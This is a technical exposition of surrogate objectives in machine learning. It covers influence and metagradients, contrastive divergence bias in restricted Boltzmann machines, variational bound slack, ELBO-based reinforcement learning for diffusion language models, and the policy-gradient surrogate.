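When the curvature is positive, the recursion converges to the influence function's estimate. In one dimension with constant curvature h and gradient g, it settles at δ = −g/h, which is the earlier formula. For the mean of ten numbers and a learning rate of 0.1, δ covers 65% of the distance to that value in 10 steps and 99.5% in 50. When the curvature is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and δ grows without limit. The most negative eigenvalue that Schioppa and colleagues report for their ResNet is about −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, that eigenvalue multiplies δ by 1.05 at each step, or by about 130 over 100 steps if the curvature and direction persist.

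Tracking influence over the training run also shows when an example matters. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to map animals and plants to their features. The network learns broad categories before fine ones. The example "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. They confirmed this change of sign by retraining without "dog" and tracking the loss throughout. Removing an example for only part of training had the largest effect when its influence was at its peak. An influence score from one checkpoint can therefore have the wrong sign for another.

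The main difficulty in computing a metagradient is memory. Working backwards from one test loss gives the effect of every training example at once, but it requires the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. For a run of 10,000 steps, that would mean storing 10,000 copies of the network. Saving every hundredth copy, and rerunning each stretch of 100 steps when the calculation reaches it, reduces this to about 200 copies at a time. The reruns add up to roughly one extra training run, on top of the backward calculation.

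An exact metagradient removes the errors that come from assuming a minimum, inverting a damped Hessian or ignoring the order of the data. But it is still a first-order expansion in ε, so it is reliable only for changes to the data small enough that the outcome responds linearly. That range can be tiny in an unstable run, where δ grows exponentially. Even in the most stable case, a fully converged run on the ten numbers, the metagradient makes the same error as the influence function.

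## Contrastive divergence in Boltzmann machines

The expansions in the last section approximated a loss that took a lot of computation to minimise but was easy to evaluate. For some models, such as the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), the loss is infeasible to evaluate even once. The RBM dates from the 1980s and later became a building block of early deep networks. It is a probability distribution over patterns of zeros and ones, such as black-and-white images. It has m visible units, one per pixel, and n hidden units that capture dependencies between pixels. Every visible unit has a weighted connection to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer.

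Fischer and Igel (2014), in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, define the energy of a joint state as

E(v, h) = −Σ wᵢⱼhᵢvⱼ − Σ bⱼvⱼ − Σ cᵢhᵢ,

where the w are weights and the b and c are biases. The probability of the state is e^(−E)/Z. The constant Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because neither layer has internal connections, the sum needs only 2ⁿ or 2ᵐ terms, whichever is fewer. That is about a million terms for 20 hidden units, and about 10¹⁵⁰ if the smaller layer has 500.

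The true objective is the log-likelihood, the sum of ln p(v) over the training examples. Averaged over those examples, its gradient for one weight is

⟨hᵢvⱼ⟩_data − ⟨hᵢvⱼ⟩_model.

The first average takes v from the training data and is easy to compute. It raises the probability of the training patterns. The second takes v from the model's distribution and lowers the probability of the patterns the model currently produces. Computing this second average exactly is as hard as computing Z, so in practice it has to be estimated from samples.

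Gibbs sampling can provide them. It draws all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the visible pattern is a sample from the model, but waiting that long at every update takes too much computation. Geoffrey Hinton's shortcut from 2002, contrastive divergence (CD), stops early:

1. Set the visible units to a training example v⁰ and compute the probability that each hidden unit is on.
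2. Draw the hidden units, then draw new visible units from them. This is one step.
3. Repeat for k steps in total, usually just one, and call the resulting pattern vᵏ.
4. Change each weight in proportion to p(hᵢ = 1 | v⁰)·v⁰ⱼ − p(hᵢ = 1 | vᵏ)·vᵏⱼ, averaged over a batch of examples.

Variational methods replace an intractable likelihood with a bound, while CD keeps the likelihood as its target and approximates only the gradient.

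### Why the bias grows with the weights

If all the weights are zero, the units are independent, so one step gives an exact sample and CD has no bias. As the weights grow, the starting state affects the chain for more steps.

A machine with one visible and one hidden unit shows how the error in CD-1 depends on the coupling between units. Both units take the values +1 or −1, with coupling w and zero biases, so the probability of a state is proportional to e^(wvh). When one unit is sampled given the other, it takes the opposite sign with probability 1/(1 + e^(2w)). If 90% of the training examples are +1, the average of v is 0.8 in the data and 0 in the model, which gives +1 and −1 equal probability. The log-likelihood gradient for the visible bias is the difference between these averages, 0.8 for any w. CD-1 replaces the model average with the average after one Gibbs step from the data, which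 is 0.8 · tanh²(w), so its expected estimate is 0.8 · (1 − tanh²(w)).

| Coupling w | Chance of opposite sign | True gradient | CD-1 estimate | Steps needed for half the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 70 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.8 | 0.00015 | about 3,800 |

At w = 5, the chain almost always returns the training example it started from. The two averages in the update then nearly cancel, so learning almost stops even though the model is wrong.

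In this tiny machine the estimate always has the right sign, so the bias only slows learning. In a larger machine the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the training patterns, 0.1 to similar patterns and 0.4 to a distant group that short chains never reach. Raising a parameter θ by d multiplies the distant group's probability by e^d and that of the similar patterns by e^(−d), before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The derivative of the training patterns' log-probability is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so θ should go down. But a short chain moves only between the training patterns and the similar ones, and spends one sixth of its time on the similar ones. The CD estimate is therefore +0.17, and training raises θ. After θ has risen by 1, the probability of the training patterns has dropped from 0.50 to 0.31, and the estimate is still positive.

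Fischer and Igel's tutorial gives Bengio and Delalleau's exact expression for the bias, which is the average of ∂ln p(vᵏ)/∂θ over the patterns vᵏ that the chain reaches after k steps. This derivative averages to zero over true model samples, so the bias disappears as k goes to infinity.

Fischer and Igel (2011), in *Bounding the bias of contrastive divergence learning*, derived an upper limit on its size. For any one parameter, the bias averaged over the training data is at most

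TV(q, p) · (1 − e^(−(m+n)Δ))ᵏ.

Here TV(q, p) is the total variation distance between the data and the model, and Δ is the largest change in energy that switching a single unit can cause. The bias is therefore small if the model already fits the data, if the weights are small, or if k is large. During training, the first factor shrinks as the fit improves, but the second approaches 1 as the weights grow.

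The bound is much too loose for choosing k. In the two-unit machine at w = 1, each step removes 42% of the remaining bias, but the bound guarantees a reduction of only 1.8%. With 32 units and Δ = 1, the guaranteed reduction per step is about one part in 10¹⁴.

### Likelihood that rises and then falls

Testing whether the bias matters requires machines small enough for the likelihood to be computed exactly. In *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, Fischer and Igel (2010) trained such machines on artificial data sets and found that the log-likelihood could fall steadily during training, especially when the data were hard for an RBM to learn.

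Bars-and-Stripes, one of the data sets in these experiments, consists of 4 × 4 images in which either every row or every column has a single colour. It has 32 patterns, counting the all-black and all-white images twice. In Labeled Shifter, another of the data sets, each pattern contains eight random bits, a copy of them shifted one place left, one place right or not at all, and three bits that label the shift. This gives 768 patterns of 19 bits. A perfect model of the Shifter data has a log-likelihood of −5,102, while one that gives all 19-bit patterns equal probability scores about −10,114.

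The later tutorial plots the median log-likelihood over 25 runs of 20,000 iterations on Bars-and-Stripes, using 16 hidden units. With small k, the log-likelihood rose at first and then declined for the rest of training. Larger values of k, up to 100, gave a higher peak and a smaller decline. The tutorial attributes the decline to growing weights, which slow the chain and increase the bias.

Bengio and Delalleau had found that most components of the update have the right sign, so the errors might mainly affect its size. Fischer and Igel tested this in *Training RBMs Based on the Signs of the CD Approximation* (2011) with an optimiser that uses only the signs. They gave each machine as many hidden units as visible ones and repeated every experiment 25 times. With CD-1 on the Shifter data, the log-likelihood still rose briefly and then fell. With CD-100, it stalled at a poor level. On Bars-and-Stripes,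 it stalled with the default settings and fell when they limited the step sizes. The same optimiser with the exact gradient learned good models of all four data sets in a few iterations. This is strong evidence that the approximation caused the failure, since the model and the optimiser were both capable of the task. Evidently, a small share of wrong signs can seriously harm training if the errors persist in the same direction.

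Schulz, Müller and Behnke (2010), in *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning*, started from the same observation, that training without regularisation degrades after an initial improvement. They were more optimistic about avoiding this, since relatively simple variants of CD gave good results without regularisation and only the learning rate needed careful tuning. But faster learning made divergence more likely, so they still needed a way to tell when to stop training.

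### Why the usual monitors missed the fall

The most common measure for monitoring training is the reconstruction error, the difference between a training example and the pattern that the chain returns after one step. CD provides it with almost no extra computation. Fischer and Igel found that it does not rise when the likelihood falls. *A Neighborhood-Based Stopping Criterion for Contrastive Divergence* likewise reports that in many cases the error changes in one direction throughout training while the likelihood reverses direction.

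In the example with the distant group, the chance that a short chain leaves the training patterns falls from 17% to 7% as θ rises by 1, so reconstruction improves while the likelihood gets worse. A slow chain also reconstructs well because it hardly moves. The reconstruction error depends on the same short chain as the update, so it also misses patterns that the chain rarely reaches.

Pseudo-likelihood, another monitor, measures how well the model predicts each visible unit from all the others. It takes little compute because it avoids Z, but it compares each training pattern only with patterns that differ in one unit, so it can also miss probability that has built up far from the training patterns. These monitors are still in use. *Machine Learning Topological Order from Defect Partition Functions* (2026), a physics paper, tracks reconstruction error, free energy and pseudo-likelihood while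 training an RBM.

Schulz, Müller and Behnke found that annealed importance sampling completely failed to detect divergence in certain cases, although it estimates Z itself and so should do better. The method draws many samples from a simple distribution whose normalizing constant is known, moves them through a series of intermediate distributions to the model, and weights each one according to how the probabilities changed on the way. The average weight times the known constant estimates Z.

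This is probably because the average is correct only over very many samples. If a few rare samples should contribute most of the average, a typical run misses them, so it underestimates Z and overestimates the likelihood. In the example, if the estimate of Z missed the distant group, the estimated probability of the training patterns would rise from 0.83 to 0.93 as θ changes, while the true probability fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

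### Whether CD has an objective at all

Unlike the surrogates discussed so far, which are functions with a value at every point, CD provides only a direction. Tieleman (2007) proved in *Some investigations into energy-based models* that this direction need not be the gradient of any function.

Tieleman's proof uses an RBM with one visible and one hidden unit, both taking values 0 or 1, and a single training example in which the visible unit is 1. If the expected CD-1 update were a gradient, adding it up along any path between the same two parameter settings would give the same total. Raising the visible bias from 0 to 1 and then the weight from 0 to 1 gives 0.5109, while raising the weight first gives 0.4961. The totals differ by about 0.015, so the expected update is not the gradient of any function.

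The name "contrastive divergence" refers to a function, which *Optimizing the Unknown* (2025) gives as KL(data‖model) − KL(short-run samples‖model). The usual update is not the gradient of this function, because it leaves out how the parameters affect the short-run samples.

CD is therefore more accurately called a surrogate gradient. As a result, the ratio test lacks both its numerator and its denominator, the predicted improvement.

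The lack of an objective also means that training could in principle cycle. In *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) constructed a regularisation function that makes CD-1 cycle forever. They also proved that the update has a fixed point for a large class of regularisers. Tieleman warns in his thesis that the cycling result may have no practical relevance, since he had never seen CD alone fail to have a fixed point. Bias is a simpler explanation for the falling likelihoods, and it would be a problem even if CD were the gradient of some other function.

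Hyvärinen showed that, for Boltzmann machines without hidden units, one version of CD-1 moves, on average, in the direction of the gradient of a pseudo-likelihood.

### When CD converges

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family*, prove that CD with a fixed number of steps can recover the true parameters. Their theorem covers exponential families, models whose log-likelihood has a single peak. This includes Boltzmann machines without hidden units but excludes RBMs. The main conditions are these:

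- The data come from the model itself, at some true parameter value.
- The parameters stay in a bounded region with the true value in its interior. An update that would leave the region is moved back to its edge.
- Within the region, every step of the chain shrinks its distance from equilibrium by at least a fixed factor α below 1.
- The number of steps is large enough, and the learning rate small enough, for the log-likelihood's curvature to outweigh the bias.

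Under these conditions and some technical ones, the bias is at most a constant times αᵏ times the distance between the parameters and the maximum-likelihood estimate, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The bias therefore shrinks as the parameters approach the estimate. They move quickly towards it and then fluctuate around it, and their average over time approaches the true value at a rate of roughly n^(−1/3) for n examples. In a two-variable Gaussian example with α = 0.67, the conditions hold for k ≥ 4.

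Jiang and colleagues also ran CD-1 on a machine with two visible units, each taking the value ±1, and a true coupling of 0.5. The estimated coupling moved to the maximum-likelihood estimate and stayed nearby, varying less with larger samples. The allowed region capped the coupling at 1.5, where the two units still have about a 5% chance of taking opposite signs, so even one sampling step was informative.

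The theorem and the falling likelihoods are compatible because an RBM with finite weights gives some probability to every pattern, including the 65,506 images of 16 pixels that are not in Bars-and-Stripes. Removing that probability takes ever larger weights, so the best fit does not lie inside any bounded region, and α approaches 1 as training proceeds. For RBMs, Jiang and colleagues only conjecture that CD wanders around local peaks of the likelihood. The 2010 experiments are evidence against this conjecture when k is small and the weights are unconstrained.

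*Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (2025) improves on earlier rates. It shows that CD can reach the standard statistical rate of n^(−1/2) when it uses each example once, and nearly that rate when it reuses a fixed data set.

### Remedies and their limits

Longer chains reduce the bias directly, but the computation grows in proportion to k, and the required k can rise quickly, as the two-unit table shows. Fischer and Igel reported that 1,000 iterations on Bars-and-Stripes took 0.14 seconds with one step and 0.8 seconds with ten.

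Persistent chains continue from their state at the previous update instead of restarting at the data, so over many updates they can travel far from the training patterns. *Uniform-in-time convergence bounds for Persistent Contrastive Divergence algorithms* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the distribution, so the chains can keep up with the model. When the weights are large, the chains move too slowly to keep up, and in the 2010 experiments the likelihood also fell with persistent chains and with a faster-mixing variant.

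Weight decay works like a soft trust region because it pulls the weights towards zero, where CD is exact. In the tutorial's CD-1 runs on Bars-and-Stripes, a strength of 0.0005 prevented the fall in likelihood, while 0.00005 was too weak and 0.05 kept the likelihood low. The right value could be found because the exact likelihood was available. Schulz, Müller and Behnke point out that one cannot determine these settings even for medium-sized machines.

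Parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures. A chain at temperature T divides all energies by T, so a coupling of 5 at T = 5 acts like a coupling of 1, and the chance of an opposite sign rises from 0.00005 to 0.12. The hot chains move freely between distant groups of patterns. Neighbouring chains sometimes swap states, with a probability chosen to keep each chain's distribution correct, which brings distant patterns to the chain at T = 1. With enough chains, the tutorial's likelihood curves no longer fell. Four chains gave models about as good as CD-10 did, with less computation. However, these machines had only 32 units, and a larger model may need many more temperatures.

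Despite these alternatives, *Sample-based training of quantum generative models* (2025) still describes CD as the main heuristic for training RBMs, and *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) notes that practical training relies on chains that stop before equilibrium. The same bias affects newer energy-based models, in which a deep network computes the energy of a continuous input such as a colour image. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) explains that researchers have extended CD to these models using Langevin sampling, which moves a sample along the gradient of the energy and adds noise. *Optimizing the Unknown* describes the resulting error as bounded but not negligible. The paper accepts this error because it uses the model only to find promising search regions, which doesn't require an exact density at every iteration.

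## Variational bounds whose slack changes during training

Contrastive divergence gives only a direction, and nothing guarantees that following it improves the likelihood. The safest surrogates do come with a guarantee. They are bounds that touch the true objective at the reference point and never cross it. To minimise f, we need a surrogate s with s(x₀) = f(x₀) and s(x) ≥ f(x) everywhere. If x₁ is any point where s is no higher than it was at x₀, then

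f(x₁) ≤ s(x₁) ≤ s(x₀) = f(x₀).

So f cannot get worse, however far x₁ is from x₀. Majorise-minimise methods repeat this step, building a new bound at each new point. When the goal is to maximise f, the inequalities reverse and the surrogate is a lower bound. Trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, is derived from a penalised lower bound of this kind. Because f always improves by at least as much as the surrogate, ρ in the ratio test is never below 1 and the method needs no trust region.

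The curvature of √(1 + x²) never exceeds 1, so a quadratic that matches its value and slope at x and has curvature 1 lies above the function. Each step moves to the quadratic's minimum, at x − x/√(1 + x²). From 1.1, where Newton's method diverged, two steps reach 0.36 and then 0.02. From 10, where Newton's first step goes to −1,000, this method takes 11 steps to reach 0.04. It is slow at first because the bound curves much more than the function does far from 0.

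### Expectation-maximisation

Many statistical models explain an observation x by a hidden variable z that nobody recorded. The likelihood of x is then a sum over all values of z, and its logarithm is often hard to maximise directly. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, published in 1977, maximises a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q over the hidden variable. Since p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z|x) for every possible z, taking logarithms and averaging over q gives

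ln p(x) = E_q[ln p(x, z) − ln q(z)] + KL(q ‖ p(z|x)).

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The KL term is its slack, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of the hidden variable given the observation. EM alternates between two steps:

1. Set q to the posterior under the current parameters, so that the bound touches the log-likelihood.
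2. Hold q fixed and choose the parameters that maximise the bound.

EM is the maximising counterpart of majorise-minimise. Each step maximises a lower bound that equals the log-likelihood at the current estimate, so the likelihood can never fall. Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin. A share w of them land heads 80% of the time, and the rest 40%. Someone draws and tosses 100 coins without noting their kinds, and 70 land heads. The most likely value of w is 0.75. If EM starts at w = 0.5, a coin that landed heads was of the first kind with probability 2/3, and one that landed tails with probability 1/4. The new estimate is the average of these probabilities over all 100 coins, 0.7 · 2/3 + 0.3 · 1/4 = 0.54. This step raises the bound by 0.35 nats and the log-likelihood by 0.64, which leaves a gap of 0.29 nats between them. Each later step covers roughly a sixth of the remaining distance to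 0.75.

### Losing contact with the likelihood

In larger models the posterior is too complicated to compute, so variational methods pick the best q from a simpler family. The slack then stays above zero, and the argument loses its last link, the equality at x₀. What remains is

change in ln p(x) = change in the bound + change in the slack.

If a step reduces the slack by more than it raises the bound, the likelihood falls. Training therefore favours parameters that make the posterior easy to approximate, even when they explain the data less well.

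A posterior over two hidden variables shows how large the effect can be. Let it be Gaussian, with unit variances and correlation r, and let q treat the two variables as independent. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, show that the best q has the right means, and that its variances are the reciprocals of the diagonal entries of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix. Here both variances are 1 − r². The slack is half the log of the ratio between the determinants of the two covariance matrices:

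½ ln[(1 − r²)/(1 − r²)²] = −½ ln(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | True variance | Variance under q | Slack in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.96 |

Now suppose that r is the parameter being trained, and that the log-likelihood per example is −10(r − 0.9)² plus a constant. The likelihood peaks at 0.9, but the bound peaks at 0.79. Moving from 0.9 to 0.79 raises the bound by 0.22 nats and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.11 nats. More data would not help, because every new example adds its own slack. If the slack were instead 2 nats at every r, the bound would also peak at 0.9.

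### Biases in time-series models

Turner and Sahani (2011) studied this problem in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, using models where each hidden value is λ times the previous one plus noise. When λ is close to 1, the process changes slowly and neighbouring values are strongly correlated. They report that an approximation which treats the time steps as independent does not pass uncertainty from one step to the next. With two time steps and no observations, the approximate variance is 1 − λ² times the true variance, or 2% of it at λ = 0.99. The approximation can therefore look most certain where it is least accurate. The technical report adds a model that switches rarely between two equally likely states. The best independent approximation puts almost all its probability on one of them.

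The second problem concerns the parameters. An earlier version of the chapter, written with Berkes, works through a model small enough to compute the exact likelihood. The model has two hidden series and two time steps, and each observation is the sum of the two hidden values plus noise. The datasets held over 10,000 samples, so sampling error was negligible. The results below are for the bounds in one setting, with λ = 0.9, a hidden noise variance of 0.19 and an observation noise variance of 0.43, where only λ is treated as unknown.

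| What q treats as independent | Slack at the true λ | Estimate of λ (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| The two time steps | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| The two series | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The first two approximations give the same estimate, although one is looser, because their slacks differ by 0.10 nats at every λ. Turner and colleagues therefore argue that a bound used to learn parameters should be equally tight everywhere rather than as tight as possible. All the approximations underestimate λ, by almost 1 in the worst cases.

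Treating the time steps as independent gave estimates of the observation noise that were too low, and treating the series as independent gave estimates that were too high. Treating everything as independent combined the two errors, and this loosest bound gave the best estimate over a fairly large range of settings. Learning λ and the observation noise together removed that advantage. The biases were then often very large, and different true values led to the same estimate, which made the result impossible to correct afterwards. The bounds still did better than plugging in a single best guess for the hidden values, which drove the estimated noise to zero.

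A model can also make its bound tight by ignoring the hidden variable. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) considers a language model that first picks a hidden strategy and then writes an answer. If the answer doesn't depend on the strategy, the posterior over strategies equals the prior. This solution can reach the optimum of the bound. It is also close to where training starts, because the pretrained model that writes the answer already does so without a strategy.

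### The bound in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, so the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities (a token is a word or part of one). A diffusion language model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The probability of a text then adds up over all the orders that could have produced it, and 256 tokens have about 10⁵⁰⁷ orders. Developers therefore train these models on an ELBO. They mask a random fraction t of the tokens, ask the model π to predict them, and compute

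ELBO(x) = E[(1/t) · Σ ln π(xᵢ | partly masked text)],

where the sum runs over the masked positions. The hidden variable is the path from masks to text. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) derives the slack for a version that can also revise tokens. It is again a KL divergence, from the model's posterior over paths to the random process that added the masks.

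Pretraining only has to raise the ELBO, but reinforcement learning also has to lower it for some answers. A typical method samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and gives each an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average. It then raises ln π(x) for answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Since ln π(x) cannot be computed directly, many methods use the ELBO instead, and *LLaDA2.1* (2026) does so at large scale. Raising this lower bound raises the minimum value the likelihood can take, but lowering it places no upper limit on the likelihood.

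A two-token answer can be generated in only two orders. Its likelihood is the average of its probabilities under the two orders, and its ELBO is the average of their logarithms. If both orders give it probability 0.3, the bound is tight at ln 0.3 = −1.20. Suppose the answer is bad, and an update changes the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.01. The ELBO drops to −2.48, which suggests the answer has become less likely, but its probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.355.

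### An upper bound for bad answers

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, published a remedy in October 2025. SPG, short for sandwiched policy gradient, raises the ELBO on good answers and lowers an upper bound on bad ones. Multiplying an upper bound by a negative advantage gives a lower bound, so the whole objective never exceeds the true one. Apart from a constant, the upper bound is

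(1/β) · Σ ln E[(1/t) · π(xᵢ | partly masked text)^β],

where the sum runs over all tokens and the average counts only the cases in which token i is masked. The setting β is at least 1, and values near 1 make the bound tighter.

The main difference from the ELBO is that the upper bound has the logarithm outside the average. The ELBO can keep falling if the model makes an already unlikely prediction even less likely, as happened to the second order in the example. The gradient of the upper bound weights each prediction in proportion to π^β, so unlikely predictions have little effect and the gradient comes mostly from the ones that make the bad answer probable.

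The guarantee is weaker for texts longer than β tokens, because the constant then grows without limit as the number of denoising steps increases. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, but it keeps the bound from touching the log-likelihood, so the majorise-minimise argument doesn't apply. In the two-token example, suppose all four single-token predictions start out equal, and the update moves them to 0.875 and 0.8 in one order and 0.1 and 0.1 in the other. With β = 1, the upper bound falls by 0.31 nats while the ELBO falls by 1.28, so the upper bound gives a much smaller incentive to make this harmful update but doesn't remove it.

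Estimating the upper bound from a few random maskings also introduces a bias, because the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. Wang and colleagues therefore use a mixture of the two bounds for bad answers. They prove that the best mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone, but they weight the bounds equally instead of computing the best proportion. Because the model writes answers in blocks of 32 tokens, they also mask tokens at random within one block during training, leave earlier blocks almost unmasked and mask later ones completely.

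### How much the upper bound helped

Wang and colleagues used SPG to train LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), Sudoku, and Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With answers of 256 tokens, SPG scored higher on all four than the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in their comparison: 86.1% against 82.5% on GSM8K, 40.0% against 37.4% on MATH500, 70.7% against 52.3% on Countdown, and 94.0% against 67.0% on Sudoku.

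A second experiment changed only the treatment of bad answers. These scores are averages over three answer lengths.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 68.8% |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9% | 37.4% | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| Lower the upper bound | 81.6% | 36.7% | 69.3% | 86.1% |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1% | 38.4% | 69.9% | 90.0% |

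Lowering the ELBO on bad answers was much better than ignoring them, so the harmful case in the example can't be typical. Replacing the ELBO with the mixture added 1.0 to 7.6 points. On Sudoku, scores from training with the ELBO rose quickly and then levelled off early, which fits the theory. But most of SPG's lead on Sudoku and Countdown came from changes other than the mixture. UniGRPO, an earlier method that also uses the ELBO, averaged 63.0% on Sudoku, 19 points below SPG's ELBO version. Block-wise masking alone raised the mixture's Countdown score from 62.8% to 69.9%.

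The absolute scores are probably somewhat too high because Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for each method, which is another instance of the optimiser's curse. They also chose β by test accuracy, which could benefit only SPG.

### Keeping the bound tight

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiPOD* that SPG addresses only part of the problem. In an ideally trained model, the slack is zero. Because the slack can't be negative, its gradient is also zero there, so the ELBO and the log-likelihood have the same gradient. Reinforcement learning then moves the model away from this point. The slack grows, and part of each update changes the slack instead of the likelihood. Even a valid lower bound on the whole objective doesn't prevent this, because its gradient can still be wrong.

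In a two-token model small enough for exact calculation, the slack grew substantially with FPO, a method that uses the ELBO for all answers. It grew less with SPG, but still considerably.

Their remedy is to add a small term to every update that raises the ELBO on the model's own recent answers, good and bad alike. This term doesn't push the model toward different answers, because the average log-likelihood of its own answers is already at its maximum. The average ELBO can then rise only if the slack shrinks. In the identity above, the term plays the role of EM's first step, which makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the average ELBO is brought within ε of its optimum before each policy update, small enough updates improve the expected reward until the true gradient is of order √ε. The practical version takes a single combined step instead, so the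 theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

| Method, 256 tokens | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5% | 36.6% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| FPO with tightening | 83.2% | 37.0% | 75.4% | 25.8% |
| SPG | 84.2% | 37.8% | 52.0% | 25.1% |
| SPG with tightening | 84.9% | 40.0% | 80.1% | 97.6% |

The direction is the same in all eight comparisons, but the size of the puzzle gains is uncertain. Wang and colleagues gave the model three worked Sudoku examples, which partly explains why SPG does so much worse here. However, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, also tested SPG on Sudoku without examples, and it scored 88.2% at the same length. The 72-point gain may therefore be due largely to one training setup or an unlucky run. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that results can differ substantially between random seeds.

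### Doing without the bound

Tang and colleagues point out a second mismatch. The ELBO is based on random masking, but these models usually fill in the tokens they are most confident about first. So even the exact likelihood under random orders would not be the probability that the model produced its answers.

GDSD takes the old model's log-probabilities for the masked tokens, shifts them in proportion to the answer's advantage, and trains the new model to match, without ever forming a likelihood. Averaged over three lengths, it scored 89.4% on Sudoku against SPG's 82.4%, 83.1% on Countdown against 69.9%, 85.4% on GSM8K against 84.2%, and 40.6% on MATH500 against 38.4%. In the same comparison, ESPO, which uses the ELBO without an upper bound, beat SPG on all of these benchmarks except GSM8K, so good results from an ELBO evidently don't require an upper bound.

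Another option is to add up the log-probabilities of the steps the model actually took. Each is easy to compute, but there are many of them. When Wang and colleagues tried a method of this kind, each update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 for SPG. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, reduce the computation by updating on selected steps only. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses a subset of steps, and includes the probability of the model's choice of which positions to fill. Its method reached SPG's final accuracy in about 15 hours of training instead of 18, and then exceeded it. On MATH500, it scored 4.0 points higher than bound-based methods at 128 tokens and 2.4 points higher at 512.

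Other work keeps the ELBO but relies on it less. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ELBO values only between answers to the same prompt, so any slack the answers share cancels out. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns against ranking diffusion language models by their ELBOs, because slack differs between models by unknown amounts and so doesn't cancel. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the training instability to noise in the ELBO estimate, which would be a problem even if the bound were tight.

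In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators trained with ELBO-based likelihood estimates reached 0.95 on GenEval, an image-generation benchmark, up to 4.68 times as fast as those trained with FlowGRPO, which follows the sampling path. The choice of policy-gradient loss made little difference once the likelihood estimate and the sampling method were fixed.

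## The policy-gradient surrogate in reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning methods in the last section needed a bound because the probability of an answer was infeasible to compute. Most policies give that probability directly, but their performance is still hard to optimise because a policy determines both what an agent does and which situations it meets. Data from an old policy cover only the situations that policy led to.

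An agent following policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value, and the weights of all future steps add up to 100. The true objective η(π) is the expected return. Measuring it for a new policy requires running that policy, often for a long time.

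The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy π. The advantage A(s, a) is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, instead of following π throughout. In every state, the advantage averages to zero when actions are drawn from π.

### Keeping the old policy's states

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies, now known as the performance difference identity:

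η(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a).

ρ′(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy π′, and A contains the advantages under the old policy π. The proof uses the fact that each step's advantage is, on average, the reward plus γ times the next state's value, minus the current state's value. When we add up these terms along a run of the new policy, discounting later steps, the values of all states after the first cancel. This leaves the run's return minus the value of its starting state, which averages η(π′) − η(π).

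The visits ρ′ are unknown until someone runs the new policy. The surrogate therefore uses the old policy's visits, ρ:

L(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a).

Only π′(a|s) changes during the optimisation, and the policy network can compute it for any stored state. Because the stored actions came from the old policy, the surrogate weights each sample by the importance ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s).

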